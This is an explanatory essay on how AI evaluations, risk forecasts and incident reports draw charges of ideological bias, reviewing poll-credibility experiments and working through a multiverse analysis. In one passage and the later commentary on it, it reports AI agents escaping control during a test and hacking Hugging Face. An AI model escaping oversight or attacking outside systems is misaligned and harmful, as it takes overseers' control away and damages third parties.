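# Defending AI evaluations and forecasts against charges of ideological bias

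## What a charge of ideological bias says about an AI result

A charge of ideological bias is the claim that a result came out as it did because of its authors' political, moral or group commitments. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), people make this charge against test scores, forecasts and accounts of accidents. They often also allege a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or career stake in the result. A researcher can have a conflict of interest without an ideological bias, or the reverse. For example, someone can own shares in an AI company but have no strong views about the future of humanity.

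An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

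A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

A risk forecast is a statement about harm that AI may cause, usually with a probability attached. In January 2024, the organization AI Impacts published a much-quoted one from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

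An incident analysis describes a real event in which an AI system caused harm or someone misused it, and makes claims about the system's role. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside researchers to investigate. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, their 91-page report described a much bigger operation than anyone had suspected.

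### Who accuses whom

People who argue over such results fall into factions that share a position and tend to accept or reject results together. Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the online debate had begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the usual insults.

"Doomers" think advanced AI may kill or permanently subjugate humanity. Some have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much measurable good as possible, and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Critics attacked them most bluntly in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts that the researcher Parker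 Thayer saw it as a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI, and pointed out that two major funders of the doomers, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invest in Anthropic. (Musk owns a competing AI company, so the same kind of objection applies to him.) Academics make a milder version of the complaint. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports criticism that the influence of effective altruism and longtermism has made AI safety research ideologically homogeneous and shut out other voices. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island".

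Accelerationists want fast development and, according to *PRISM* (2025), trust markets and innovation to solve the problems that arise. Their opponents accuse them of denial, as Futrelle's title does, using a word familiar from the climate dispute. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, is an obvious target for suspicion. Its *Don't Panic* (2026), a "skeptic's guide" to forecasts of mass job loss, cites a World Economic Forum survey projecting that AI and related technology will create 11 million jobs and replace 9 million. But CEI also includes the survey's finding that 40 percent of employers expect AI to help them reduce their workforces, so an accusation of one-sided quotation would fail, at least on that passage.

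Another faction cares most about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to labor rights. Its members say talk of extinction draws money and attention away from these harms, an objection that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the "Distraction Argument". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes this argument against executives. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, add that numerical estimates of extinction risk create an "illusion of neutrality", because expected-value calculations give more weight to whatever is easy to multiply and leave out rights and dignity.

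The US government has made this charge against this faction too. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to remove what it described as "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" from AI development. Biometric Update reported that NIST then told its outside scientific partners to delete "AI safety", "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from their objectives.

AI companies face opposite accusations, sometimes about the same subject. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an unnamed industry figure who had worked with the model said that some of the public statements were exaggerated. Anthropic answered that it and about 50 partners had identified more than 10,000 of the worst vulnerabilities in important software. It added that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 flaws while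 testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model. Those numbers are decent evidence against the claim that Mythos was just a somewhat better coding model, but they don't show whether withholding it was prudent or good marketing.

OpenAI faces suspicion for publishing reassuring findings. Kollmeyer reported that an OpenAI study of April 2026 put only 18 percent of US jobs at "relatively higher risk" of disappearing soon, and Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported the study's suggestion that AI might even increase demand for some kinds of work. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, had resigned in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy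 arm" of the company.

Governments also publish AI evaluations, and they compete with other governments. When CAISI released an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, "The report is clear that American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open models, drew on the report's own data to attack its motives and framing, and said it turned open science into a security scare. A year later, China's foreign ministry dismissed an American advisory on Chinese AI companies as smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

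### Where the bias is supposed to enter

A charge of bias is too vague to check until the critic says which part of the work the researchers' commitments affected. The AI Impacts survey is a useful example, because Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to nearly every part of it.

Some critics objected to the survey's choice of questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because some questions required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. He argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen.

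Others criticized the choice of respondents. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the team had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, and speculated that people with less email and more desire to speak up were more likely to answer. Both points are reasonable, but we can't tell from either how far a better sample would have moved the median, or in which direction.

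Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist donors had shaped the survey's questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She said the accusation that they were effective altruists at all was "probably hard to head off".

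The choice of tasks can affect the result of an evaluation, just as the choice of respondents can affect the result of a survey. DeepSeek's report, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, showed V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while on CAISI's suite the lag was eight months. Whether the tasks were public probably explains more of this difference than national loyalty does, since developers can tune a model toward tasks they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that has public data and code, found a similar split among downloadable models in general, which trailed the best closed models by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at four months.

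Bias can also enter through the analysis. CAISI combined its scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing, rather than simply averaging them. The method gives each AI model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and a 200-point gap means about three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests, counted no more than cybersecurity, where it lost the only test by an estimated 32 percent to 46. If CAISI had weighted the nine benchmarks equally, mathematics would have made up a third of the total rather than a fifth, and the gap would probably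 have shrunk. Both schemes are defensible, so this kind of bias is hard to prove or rule out.

Wording can mislead even when the numbers are sound. Headlines about the AI Impacts survey reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered disempowerment. After the Hugging Face incident, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular summary that spoke of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but called the summary "dangerously misleading" because of its language. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further, arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that commentators who spoke of hacking had accepted the industry's story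 about its own power.

The remaining charge concerns timing. Thayer asked whether it was not "fortuitous" that Coxon spoke up so close to the introduction of a radical AI bill. A well-chosen date cannot change a result, though it can affect how many people hear of it and what they do next.

### What a motive proves

Proving that testers wanted to alarm people can at most cancel the evidence their result gave for a hazard. It is not evidence that the hazard is absent, though people regularly treat it that way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a hazard is real, and that an honest test would report danger 80 percent of the time if it is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not. A report of danger from that test multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, which raises the reader's estimate to about 67 percent. If the testers' bias raises the false alarm rate to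 40 percent, the report only doubles the odds, and the estimate rises to about 33 percent. If they would have reported danger equally often whether or not the hazard was real, the estimate stays at 20 percent.

This distinction matters in the Coxon affair. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) makes the fullest argument from Coxon's affiliations. Before working on frontier models, Coxon had been a fellow at a London institute that reportedly took effective altruist money, and had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. If accurate, this history undermines the story that the work itself frightened a programmer, and with it the inference that insiders see something outsiders do not, but it is not evidence against the forecast.

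In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of AI hype, rejects the extinction forecast and accuses the doomers of having made the AI companies richer, but he objects to the attacks on Coxon's character. He argues that Coxon is well placed to testify to what people inside those companies believe, and much less well placed to say how the world would end. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, instead considers commentators less reliable if they work in the industry. People who work in the industry have both a stake in it and inside access to it, and which matters more depends on the claim.

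A known motive is still a fair reason to look harder at a result, because it influences choices that a reader cannot see. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can count the findings that its economists did not publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks authors to record who had the final say over design, analysis and publication, and to flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research institute RAND gave peer reviewers the authors' full list of interests and asked whether the interviews, workshops or scoring contained anything that could favor the interested parties, which a reviewer can judge from the method.

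It is also not always obvious which claims serve a company's interests. A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interests, which ought to make the warning more believable. Critics reply that fear attracts investors and leads to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which they call regulatory capture. Anyone who argues from motive first has to establish what the motive is.

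### Three audiences

Specialists can inspect a method, and many will accept an unwelcome result from people they distrust if the method is sound. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists what they might ask for, including released code and data, reports of failures alongside successes, and independent verification of the central claim. But specialists do not all share one standard of evidence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) leaves open whether the friction between AI ethics and AI safety comes more from the different disciplines the two groups grew out of than from their values.

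Policymakers and the politicians, executives and commentators who lead the rival factions mostly care what a result would allow them to do. After the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action after Coxon's resignation.

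The general public sees headlines and posts about AI but rarely the methods behind a result. In one post, which drew 37 million views, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Most of what researchers know about how the public weighs a source against its message comes from survey experiments. Practices that satisfy specialists, such as releasing the code, may never reach voters. Voters may instead be swayed by a famous opponent's endorsement, even if specialists still want to see the data.

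### Less biased, or more believed

Every remedy for the charge therefore needs separate tests for bias and credibility. A practice reduces bias if it would bring the result closer to the truth even if no reader knew about it, and it raises credibility if opponents who know about it believe the result more, even if the result is unchanged.

How biased a result is can differ from how biased it looks to critics. AI Impacts contacted more people and drew on more conferences for its 2024 survey than before, in response to complaints about representativeness. That very likely improved the sample, but Mitchell still objected that the most relevant conferences were missing. CAISI committed to its benchmark suite before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick whichever tests made an American lead look largest, though it could still have chosen a suite that it expected to favor one side.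 Lutnick's remark about the 2025 evaluation changed no scores but gave critics a motive to point to.

An evaluation can also gain credibility without becoming less biased. A company that hires a respected outside evaluator benefits from the evaluator's reputation, but may have picked the one most likely to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. This rule addresses financial conflicts of interest. The paper considers evaluators' political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain, and calls for more research on them.

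## How people judge results they dislike: the evidence from polls

Before trying to make a result more credible, it helps to know how much people's reactions depend on its quality and how much on whether they like it. Researchers have studied this most closely with opinion polls, which suit experiments well because a researcher can invent two polls with the same sample and margin of error that differ only in who is ahead. If readers trust one more, they must be reacting to who is ahead. This is usually called motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, although some of the reaction may have a more innocent explanation.

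### The same poll with a different answer

*All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) reports two experiments of this kind. In April 2017, Madson and Hillygus recruited 624 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 600 after removing those who had rushed. Participants first said whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. A third were in favor and 51 percent were against. The analysis excluded the remaining 16 percent, who had no opinion.

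Everyone then saw a graph from a supposed Gallup poll. One group saw a majority for registration, 61 percent to 34, another saw those numbers reversed, and another saw a near tie, 48 to 47. The description of the method under the graph was the same for every group. Participants rated the poll from 1 to 5 for accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness, and the three ratings were averaged.

People who saw their side in the majority rated the poll two to three steps higher on that thirteen-step scale (roughly two thirds of a point to a full point out of five on the original scale) than people who saw their side in the minority. This held for both supporters and opponents of registration. When the poll showed a near tie, the two sides' ratings did not differ significantly.

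The other experiment, in October 2016, used 1,448 participants in a large national election survey. Half saw a poll with Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump by 47 percent to 46, and half saw her ahead by 51 to 42. This time the researchers named no pollster and described no method. Clinton supporters rated the nine-point lead about three steps more credible than Trump supporters did, but both groups rated the one-point lead similarly. Published polls at the time had Clinton ahead by 3 to 7 points on average, so the two invented leads were about equally unusual, each about two points outside that range.

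Madson and Hillygus didn't include a version with Trump comfortably ahead because they thought participants would find it too outlandish, so the election experiment can't show whether Clinton supporters would have reacted the same way. Only 57 percent of participants could correctly recall Clinton's lead afterwards, but the results hardly changed when the researchers analyzed only those people's responses.

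Neither experiment varied the method or the pollster, so neither shows how much a poll's quality matters compared with its answer. In *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls*, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2017) showed 1,211 American adults reports of polls on gun control and abortion. They randomly varied which side had the majority, whether Fox News or MSNBC reported the poll, and whether the report gave a lot of detail about the method or none. Participants found a poll less credible if it contradicted their own position. The news channel made no difference, even when it reported something unwelcome to its own side. The researchers cautiously suggest that detail about the method may have reduced the loss of credibility for unwelcome polls.

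The penalty was largest among people who knew the most about politics, which suggests that informed critics may not be the fairest. Madson and Hillygus looked for the same pattern in their immigration experiment and did not find it. They suspected this was because nearly all of their participants knew a lot about politics.

### When readers can see the difference in quality

The more hopeful evidence comes from *When polls disagree* (Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, 2019), an experiment in which a nationally representative sample compared polls side by side before the 2016 election. More than 900 people saw a screenshot of a news article about two election polls, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* (2019). The researchers varied whether the same candidate led in both polls and whether the polls were of high or low quality. Participants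 rated the polls' accuracy and predicted what would happen if the election took place the next day.

People again tended to believe the poll that had their candidate ahead, but this bias shrank when the polls differed in quality. More educated participants were better at identifying the high-quality poll, while the reduction in bias appeared among the less educated. Poll quality influenced whom people expected to win as well as how they rated the polls.

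A month before the election, the same researchers published *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased* (Kuru, Traugott and Pasek, 2016). They showed 299 people two equally good polls, one with Clinton ahead by 49 percent to 43 and one with Trump ahead by the same margin. Seventy percent correctly called the polls equally accurate, and almost everyone else preferred the one that favored their own party.

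Another 320 people compared a large, representative poll with a poor online one, and read an expert's explanation of which was better and why. Partisans whose candidate led in the good poll agreed that it was more accurate. Those whose candidate trailed in it said on average that the two polls were equally accurate. Kuru and his colleagues took this as proof that partisans ignore the facts, but it also looks like a partial concession, since the losing side did not claim that the bad poll was better. Someone presenting an unwelcome result might reasonably be satisfied with that response.

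These participants had a worse poll for comparison. This matters because most people who read about an AI evaluation see only one number, without a careless version to compare it with.

Reporting the numbers more fully seems to achieve less. In *Public Understanding of Political Polling Results*, an undergraduate thesis project at the University of Utah, Fregoso and Curry asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2019 about an imaginary race for Congress. Each voter read one of four descriptions of the same narrow lead, then said whether they thought the poll would accurately reflect the election result.

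| How the text described the lead | Believed the poll | Neutral | Disbelieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 1.9 percentage points | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| 48% to 46% | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| 1.9 percentage points, 48% to 46% | 55% | 24% | 21% |

Fuller wording moved some people from disbelief to neutrality but barely changed the share of believers. This is weak evidence, because with roughly 250 people per wording, chance alone would produce a seven-point gap in disbelief about one time in fifteen. It also isn't evidence about the effect of explaining the method, since none of the descriptions mentioned the sample, the margin of error or the pollster.

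Between the least and most detailed wordings, belief rose from 57 to 64 percent among Democrats and from 37 to 52 percent among independents, but fell from 62 to 42 percent among Republicans. Each figure comes from about 80 people, so the Republican drop may well be a fluke. Still, the thesis does not support the idea that extra detail reassures everyone.

People's own accounts of what they trust are much more encouraging. *Americans say open access to data and independent review inspire more trust* (Funk, Hefferon and colleagues, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 57 percent of American adults said they trust scientific findings more if the researchers make their data public. Another 34 percent said it makes no difference, and 8 percent said it makes them trust the findings less. Review by an independent committee increases trust for 52 percent, by their own account, and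 58 percent said industry funding reduces it. Among people who knew a lot about science, 69 percent said public data increases their trust, compared with 40 percent of those who knew little.

Pew asked a general question, without showing respondents a particular finding they might like or dislike. Participants in the poll experiments reacted to a specific result, and that result affected their ratings far more reliably than its presentation did. None of those experiments offered open data as such, so the comparison is rough. Still, the Pew figure alone does not justify promising a company or institute that opening its files will succeed 57 percent of the time.

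### Blaming the people who report the number

Readers also hold an unwelcome result against whoever reports it. Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, tested this on 863 Clinton and Trump voters in the week before the 2016 election. Each voter read a short, dryly worded news story about a new poll in a closely fought state, written in the style of Reuters, an agency with a reputation for neutrality. Depending on the version, the poll showed Clinton ahead by five points, Trump ahead by five points, or a tie.

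Perryman and colleagues then asked whether the article was biased against the voter's preferred candidate. When that candidate trailed, 69 percent saw at least some bias, compared with 44 percent when the candidate was tied or ahead. The pattern was almost identical for Clinton and Trump voters. The poll result explained only about 6 percent of the variation in how much bias people saw, so most of it had other causes, perhaps a general distrust of the news.

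More than two thirds of the people disappointed by a neutral report called it biased, so an accusation of bias is, on its own, very weak evidence that the work is biased. Some of the accusers may still have had a sensible point. Perryman and colleagues suggest that readers may have accepted the poll but thought the agency was wrong to choose it for a story. An AI company that publishes only its flattering benchmark scores deserves the same objection, even if every score is correct.

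In Su and McLeod's *Opinion Polls in Context* (2022), people rated polls lower when a politician had tweeted them, and the drop was bigger among Democrats than among Republicans. The paper's two experiments covered a wall on the Mexican border and health care reform. In one, 141 students saw a poll reporting growing support for the wall, either on its own or inside a tweet by Trump. Lutnick's remark about CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek may similarly have led some readers to rate the evaluation lower.

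### How honest readers can disagree about a poll

This evidence doesn't prove that people reject polls because they dislike the results. Someone using Bayesian reasoning, who starts from a prior belief and shifts it according to how strongly new evidence favors one answer, can give the same ratings without wishful thinking.

Suppose Ruth and Carl read a poll reporting that most Americans support some policy. Beforehand, Ruth thought there was an 80 percent chance that most did, and Carl thought 20 percent. Neither cares what the answer is. Both think there is a 70 percent chance that the pollster is competent. They agree that a competent pollster identifies the true majority nine times out of ten, and that a careless one is right half the time.

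Given Ruth's beliefs, a competent pollster would report majority support with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a careless one with probability 0.5. Because the poll reported majority support, her confidence that the pollster is competent rises to 0.7 × 0.74 / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 78 percent. Given Carl's beliefs, a competent pollster would report majority support with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so his confidence falls to 55 percent. If the poll had reported the opposite, Ruth's and Carl's ratings would have swapped. Madson and Hillygus found the same reversal in their immigration experiment.

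Carl gives a low credibility rating but still learns a lot from the poll. His estimate of the chance that most people support the policy rises from 20 to 47 percent, while Ruth's rises from 80 to 93. The gap between them narrows from 60 points to 46, even though they now disagree about the pollster. An experimenter who asked only about credibility would wrongly conclude that Carl had dismissed the evidence.

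The example assumes that Ruth and Carl expected different results, and in real life people's expectations usually follow their preferences. People tend to mix with others who share their views, and so overestimate how common those views are. The same could easily happen with AI. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, and whose colleagues agree, will in good faith suspect the sample when a survey reports a median estimate of 5 percent.

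Madson and Hillygus argue that their design rules out a Bayesian explanation, because people with the same prior opinion rated the poll differently depending on which result they saw. Ruth and Carl also rate a poll differently depending on its result, so the argument doesn't settle the matter. Madson and Hillygus have better evidence in the finding that both Clinton and Trump supporters grew more enthusiastic about their own candidate, by about half a point on a nine-point scale, after seeing Clinton's nine-point lead. It is hard to see why that lead would make a rational Trump supporter more enthusiastic. But Bayesian reasoning is about beliefs, not feelings such as enthusiasm. Trump supporters' enthusiasm also rose after they saw the near tie.

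Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same ambiguity throughout research on climate opinion. A climate skeptic who rejects a scientific report and accepts an article about a hoax may want to remain a skeptic, or may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the newspaper. Either motive can lead to the same belief, so researchers who observe only the belief can't tell which motive the skeptic had. Druckman and McGrath define honest reasoning more strictly than the example above does. Their honest readers may differ in which sources they trust, but they don't let their belief on the question affect how they rate a report about it. Carl would fail that test, although he is only using a surprising answer to learn about a pollster he doesn't know.

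Even moving in the opposite direction from the evidence can be sensible. Druckman and McGrath point out that if you believe a speaker knows the subject but wants the opposite of what you want, you may do well to reverse their advice. For example, someone who suspects regulatory capture could take an AI company's call for regulation as a reason to oppose it.

According to Druckman and McGrath, readers who want the truth but distrust the source will respond to evidence that meets their own standards, while readers who are protecting a conclusion will not, unless something changes their motive. Better methods are therefore a good way to answer distrustful readers but do little to persuade those protecting a conclusion.

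Two further experiments help to separate them. In *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022) asked people what they believed about a race after each of several polls. In their model, a new belief equals the old belief plus δ × (poll result − old belief), where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far a person moves toward the poll. Participants in their first experiment began with different beliefs about an imaginary race, and those beliefs tended to converge as polls came in. Participants gave each poll more weight than their existing belief, but treated it as relatively imprecise.

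The second experiment varied which party was winning and whether MSNBC or Fox reported the polls. Democrats revised their beliefs quickly when their candidate was ahead and more slowly when their candidate was behind. They were slower mainly because they clung to their earlier beliefs, and there was little sign that they considered the unwelcome polls less precise. As in the 2017 experiment on gun control and abortion, the channel had no clear effect.

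Voters who learn slowly still get close to the truth if they see enough polls. Suppose a candidate has 55 percent support, polls keep reporting that figure, and two voters start out believing it is 45 percent. The voter with a δ of 0.6 comes within one point of the truth after three polls, and the voter with a δ of 0.3 does so after seven. Voters see many polls during a campaign, but a forecast of AI catastrophe may be the only one for a year or more. A regular series of results is probably better at persuading reluctant readers than one impressive report.

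Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, came closer to isolating the motive by randomly choosing which participants to provoke. Across two experiments, 6,020 people read information for or against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Democrats and Republicans who weren't provoked moved their views in the same direction, almost exactly as far as unbiased Bayesians should, and often ended up closer together. Kim provoked the others by making them feel hostile toward the other party beforehand or by putting insults into the message. These participants took less notice of unwelcome information and more notice of welcome information, and the parties disagreed more after reading the same thing.

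Because chance decided who felt hostile, differences in knowledge or values cannot explain the result. It is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists and that its strength varies. A reader who honestly updates on a result in a calm setting may refuse to do so during a heated dispute, and most people encounter AI results during such disputes.

### Whether the same holds for AI results

The finding that people rate polls lower when they dislike the results has held up well. *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don't Necessarily Depend on Data Quality* (Traugott 2024) lists experiments that reproduced it in the United States, Mexico and England. Traugott took part in most of them, but Madson and Hillygus reached the same result separately. Who shows the bias most is less certain. Traugott's *Motivated Reasoning under Conditions of Affective Political Polarization* describes preregistered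 experiments in which people rated unwelcome polls lower on both issues he tested. Strong dislike of the other party strengthened the effect on only one issue, and that issue changed when he repeated the experiments.

Traugott also warns that nearly all of this research took place in surveys full of political questions, which may have put participants in a combative mood. The effect could be weaker on other subjects. Kuru, quoted in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Individuals Find Polls That Favor Their Candidates More Credible*, thinks drawing attention to quality could also help with forecasting models and official statistics, but the poll experiments did not test that.

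In the nearest AI counterpart, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) ran two preregistered experiments in Germany in which citizens interpreted statistics on how well AI systems allocated parking permits, drove cars and predicted which prisoners would reoffend. People's feelings about AI biased their reading of the figures in all three cases, while their views on whether the state should regulate AI did so only in some. The test differed slightly from the poll experiments because it measured whether people drew the right conclusion from the numbers, and a prior belief is a weaker excuse for misreading a table than for doubting a pollster.

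No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have done the same with AI risk forecasts, benchmark scores or incident reports. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect among the general public. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that opinion of them was less politically divided. Many people also have no settled view of AI forecasts, and the poll experiments provide little evidence about such people because researchers usually excluded them. Members of the AI factions do have settled views and are the most likely to make the charge of bias in public.

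The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the AI Impacts survey to two groups of readers, with the same sample and response rate, but tell one group that the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 percent and the other that it was 0.1 percent. They would need to ask readers beforehand what they expected, and afterwards how much they trusted the survey and what they now believed.

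## Checking whether the charge is true

An accusation of bias is sometimes right, though it may only mean that the accuser disliked the result. Authors should find out which before they defend the result, because correcting their own mistake does them much less harm than denying it and having an opponent prove it. Four checks cover most cases, and outsiders can also run them if the method is public.

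### Four checks

The first step is to ask the critic which part of the work the bias affected. Nobody can test the complaint that "these people are doomers", but if the complaint is that a survey left out the conferences where skeptics publish, someone can add those conferences and see whether the result changes. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists common weaknesses of surveys, such as loaded wording, question order and unrepresentative samples, and almost every survey has at least one. These weaknesses make a result less certain, but they support a charge of bias only if they push the answer toward what the researchers wanted.

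The next check is whether the same people would have accepted the method if the result had come out the other way. Reviewers often judge the same method differently depending on its result. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an old experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper comparing student activists with other students. The paper had two versions, identical except that one reported higher well-being among the activists and the other reported lower. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a similar experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when it led to a left-liberal conclusion.

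Authors also check their own results less carefully when the results are welcome. Applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organization took a programming test in which a simple mistake would produce either an expected or an unexpected result, assigned at random. They were almost 20 percent more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. Over many studies, this habit would leave more errors uncorrected when they favor what researchers already believe. To counter it, authors can list the checks they would have run on the opposite result and run them. They can also show colleagues the method without the result.

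Multiverse analysis means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting the whole spread of results. If nearly all versions agree with the published result, the authors' choices did not create the finding.

A final check is whether the same authors have ever published a result that goes against their supposed bias. Even one published finding of no danger shows that they don't issue warnings regardless of what they find. But this is evidence about the authors rather than the disputed result, and outsiders can't see what they chose not to publish.

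### A multiverse worked through

Suppose an institute known for warning about job losses builds a benchmark of 200 office tasks. It gives them to an AI model and to a group of office workers, and reports that the model won by 12 percentage points. Skeptics answer that the institute was always going to find that. When pressed to name a step, they dispute four choices:

- The institute gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best.
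- It kept 30 tasks whose answers had appeared online before the test.
- It counted workers who gave up partway as having failed the remaining tasks.
- It gave partial credit for unfinished work.

Each of the four choices could have gone the other way, so there are 16 versions of the analysis. This table shows the model's lead over the workers in each version, in percentage points. A negative number means the workers won.

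| | Neither | Partial credit | Quitters fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, leaked tasks dropped | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| One attempt, leaked tasks kept | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Three attempts, leaked tasks dropped | +1 | +3 | +5 | +7 |
| Three attempts, leaked tasks kept | +6 | +8 | +10 | +12 |

The institute published the largest of the sixteen numbers. The median lead is 3.5 points, so the skeptics are right that the institute's choices inflated the lead, but the model still wins in twelve versions, ties in one and loses in three. The table doesn't prove a motive. Making each choice by coin toss would have produced the largest lead one time in sixteen, which is suspicious, but the institute may have had a good reason for each choice.

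Both sides can also use the table to see which choices are most worth arguing about. Averaged over the other choices, allowing three attempts adds 6 points to the lead, including the leaked tasks adds 5, counting quitters as failures adds 4, and giving partial credit adds 2. Partial credit therefore isn't worth a long argument.

The model wins twelve of the sixteen versions and loses three, but the versions can't be counted like votes, because they all reuse the same data and some are easier to defend than others. It is hard to justify keeping the tasks with leaked answers, since the model may have seen those answers in training. Without those tasks, eight versions remain, of which the model wins five and loses three, and its median lead falls to 1 point.

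The dispute over the number of attempts is different because it is about which question to ask. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Bruderl, 2021) reexamined a project in which 29 teams used the same data to ask whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It found that the teams' answers varied widely mainly because the research question was unclear. The question is also unclear here, since it could be whether a model can do office work when someone picks the best of three tries or whether it gets the work right the first time. With the leaked tasks removed, the model leads by 1 to 7 points if it has three attempts. If it has one, the result lies between a 5-point loss and a 1-point win. Chance alone can move a score on 170 tasks by several points, so the institute could fairly say that the model does about as well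 as the workers on the first try and probably somewhat better with retries.

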